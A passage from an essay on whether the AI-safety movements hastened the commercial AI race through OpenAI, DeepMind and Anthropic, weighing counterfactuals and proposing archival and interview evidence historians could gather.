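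There is also a case that the race would have happened anyway. Google tried hard to keep Sutskever, and if he had stayed, he would have been working at the company that invented the transformer and had the most computing power. He was so convinced that larger networks would work better that he might have persuaded Google to build something like GPT-3 itself. Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, told his superiors in a 2019 email, which later came out in an antitrust case, that he was very worried about how far Google was ahead in AI. Microsoft would presumably have spent its money on its own researchers or on another start-up. People could also leave Google for commercial reasons and release a chatbot without any theory about extinction, as the founders of Character.AI did.

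It seems likely that there would have been a race without these movements, but that it would have started later and been different in character. Big technology companies were already competing for researchers, chips were getting cheaper and the transformer was public. A reasonable guess is that the public race would have started one to three years later. With fewer labs founded out of distrust, labs might also have competed more over products and less over who would control AGI.

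Some of that delay might not have lasted. If the price of computing power halves every two and a half years, a training run that costs $5 million at first costs about $2.9 million two years later. More companies could then afford to join, and they might quickly bring the technology to where it would have been without the delay. So a one-year delay in 2020 would not necessarily delay AGI by a year.

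OpenAI might have started even without the movements. Musk might have wanted a rival to Google after his quarrel with Larry Page even if nobody had written *Superintelligence*, and Altman was ambitious enough to want a part in any important technology. Even if the movements probably led to OpenAI, and OpenAI probably sped up the race, it may not be likely that the movements sped up the race. Suppose someone is 70% sure that OpenAI would not have started without the movements, and 60% sure that without OpenAI the race would have come at least a year later. She should then be only 42% sure that the movements brought the race forward by at least a year through OpenAI. They could also have done so through DeepMind or Anthropic, which would raise the overall probability.

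### What historians could still find out

In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) warn against assuming that the present state of AI was inevitable. They propose looking for decisions where a small change had large effects, and for dead ends that show what else could have happened. For the origins claim, this means studying people who turned down an opportunity as well as those who took it.

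No public record settles how much DeepMind or Anthropic needed the movements' money, but records of their early fundraising could show it. A list of everyone Demis Hassabis approached in 2010, with their replies, would show whether Thiel's firm was the only willing investor or one of several. For Anthropic, the equivalent would be a record of the offers its founders received or refused in 2021.

Researchers could also interview the first 50 employees of each lab, including people who have since left. They could ask what other job each person had been offered and check the answers against emails from the time. If most of DeepMind's early staff had been about to join Google, the movements may have changed which company they worked for without adding anyone to the field. If many had been planning careers in physics or finance and changed their minds after reading about superintelligence, the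 movements probably increased the number of people building AI.

The best evidence on timing may be in purchase orders, because companies book computing power months or years before they train a large model. If OpenAI's releases determined the timing, planned spending on language models by Google, Microsoft, Meta and the Chinese companies should have jumped soon after GPT-3 in May 2020 and again after ChatGPT. If cheaper chips and the transformer were the main causes, spending should already have been climbing steadily, with little change at those dates. Budgets drawn up before each release would be more reliable than executives' memories, because they weren't written to claim credit for the race or avoid blame for it.
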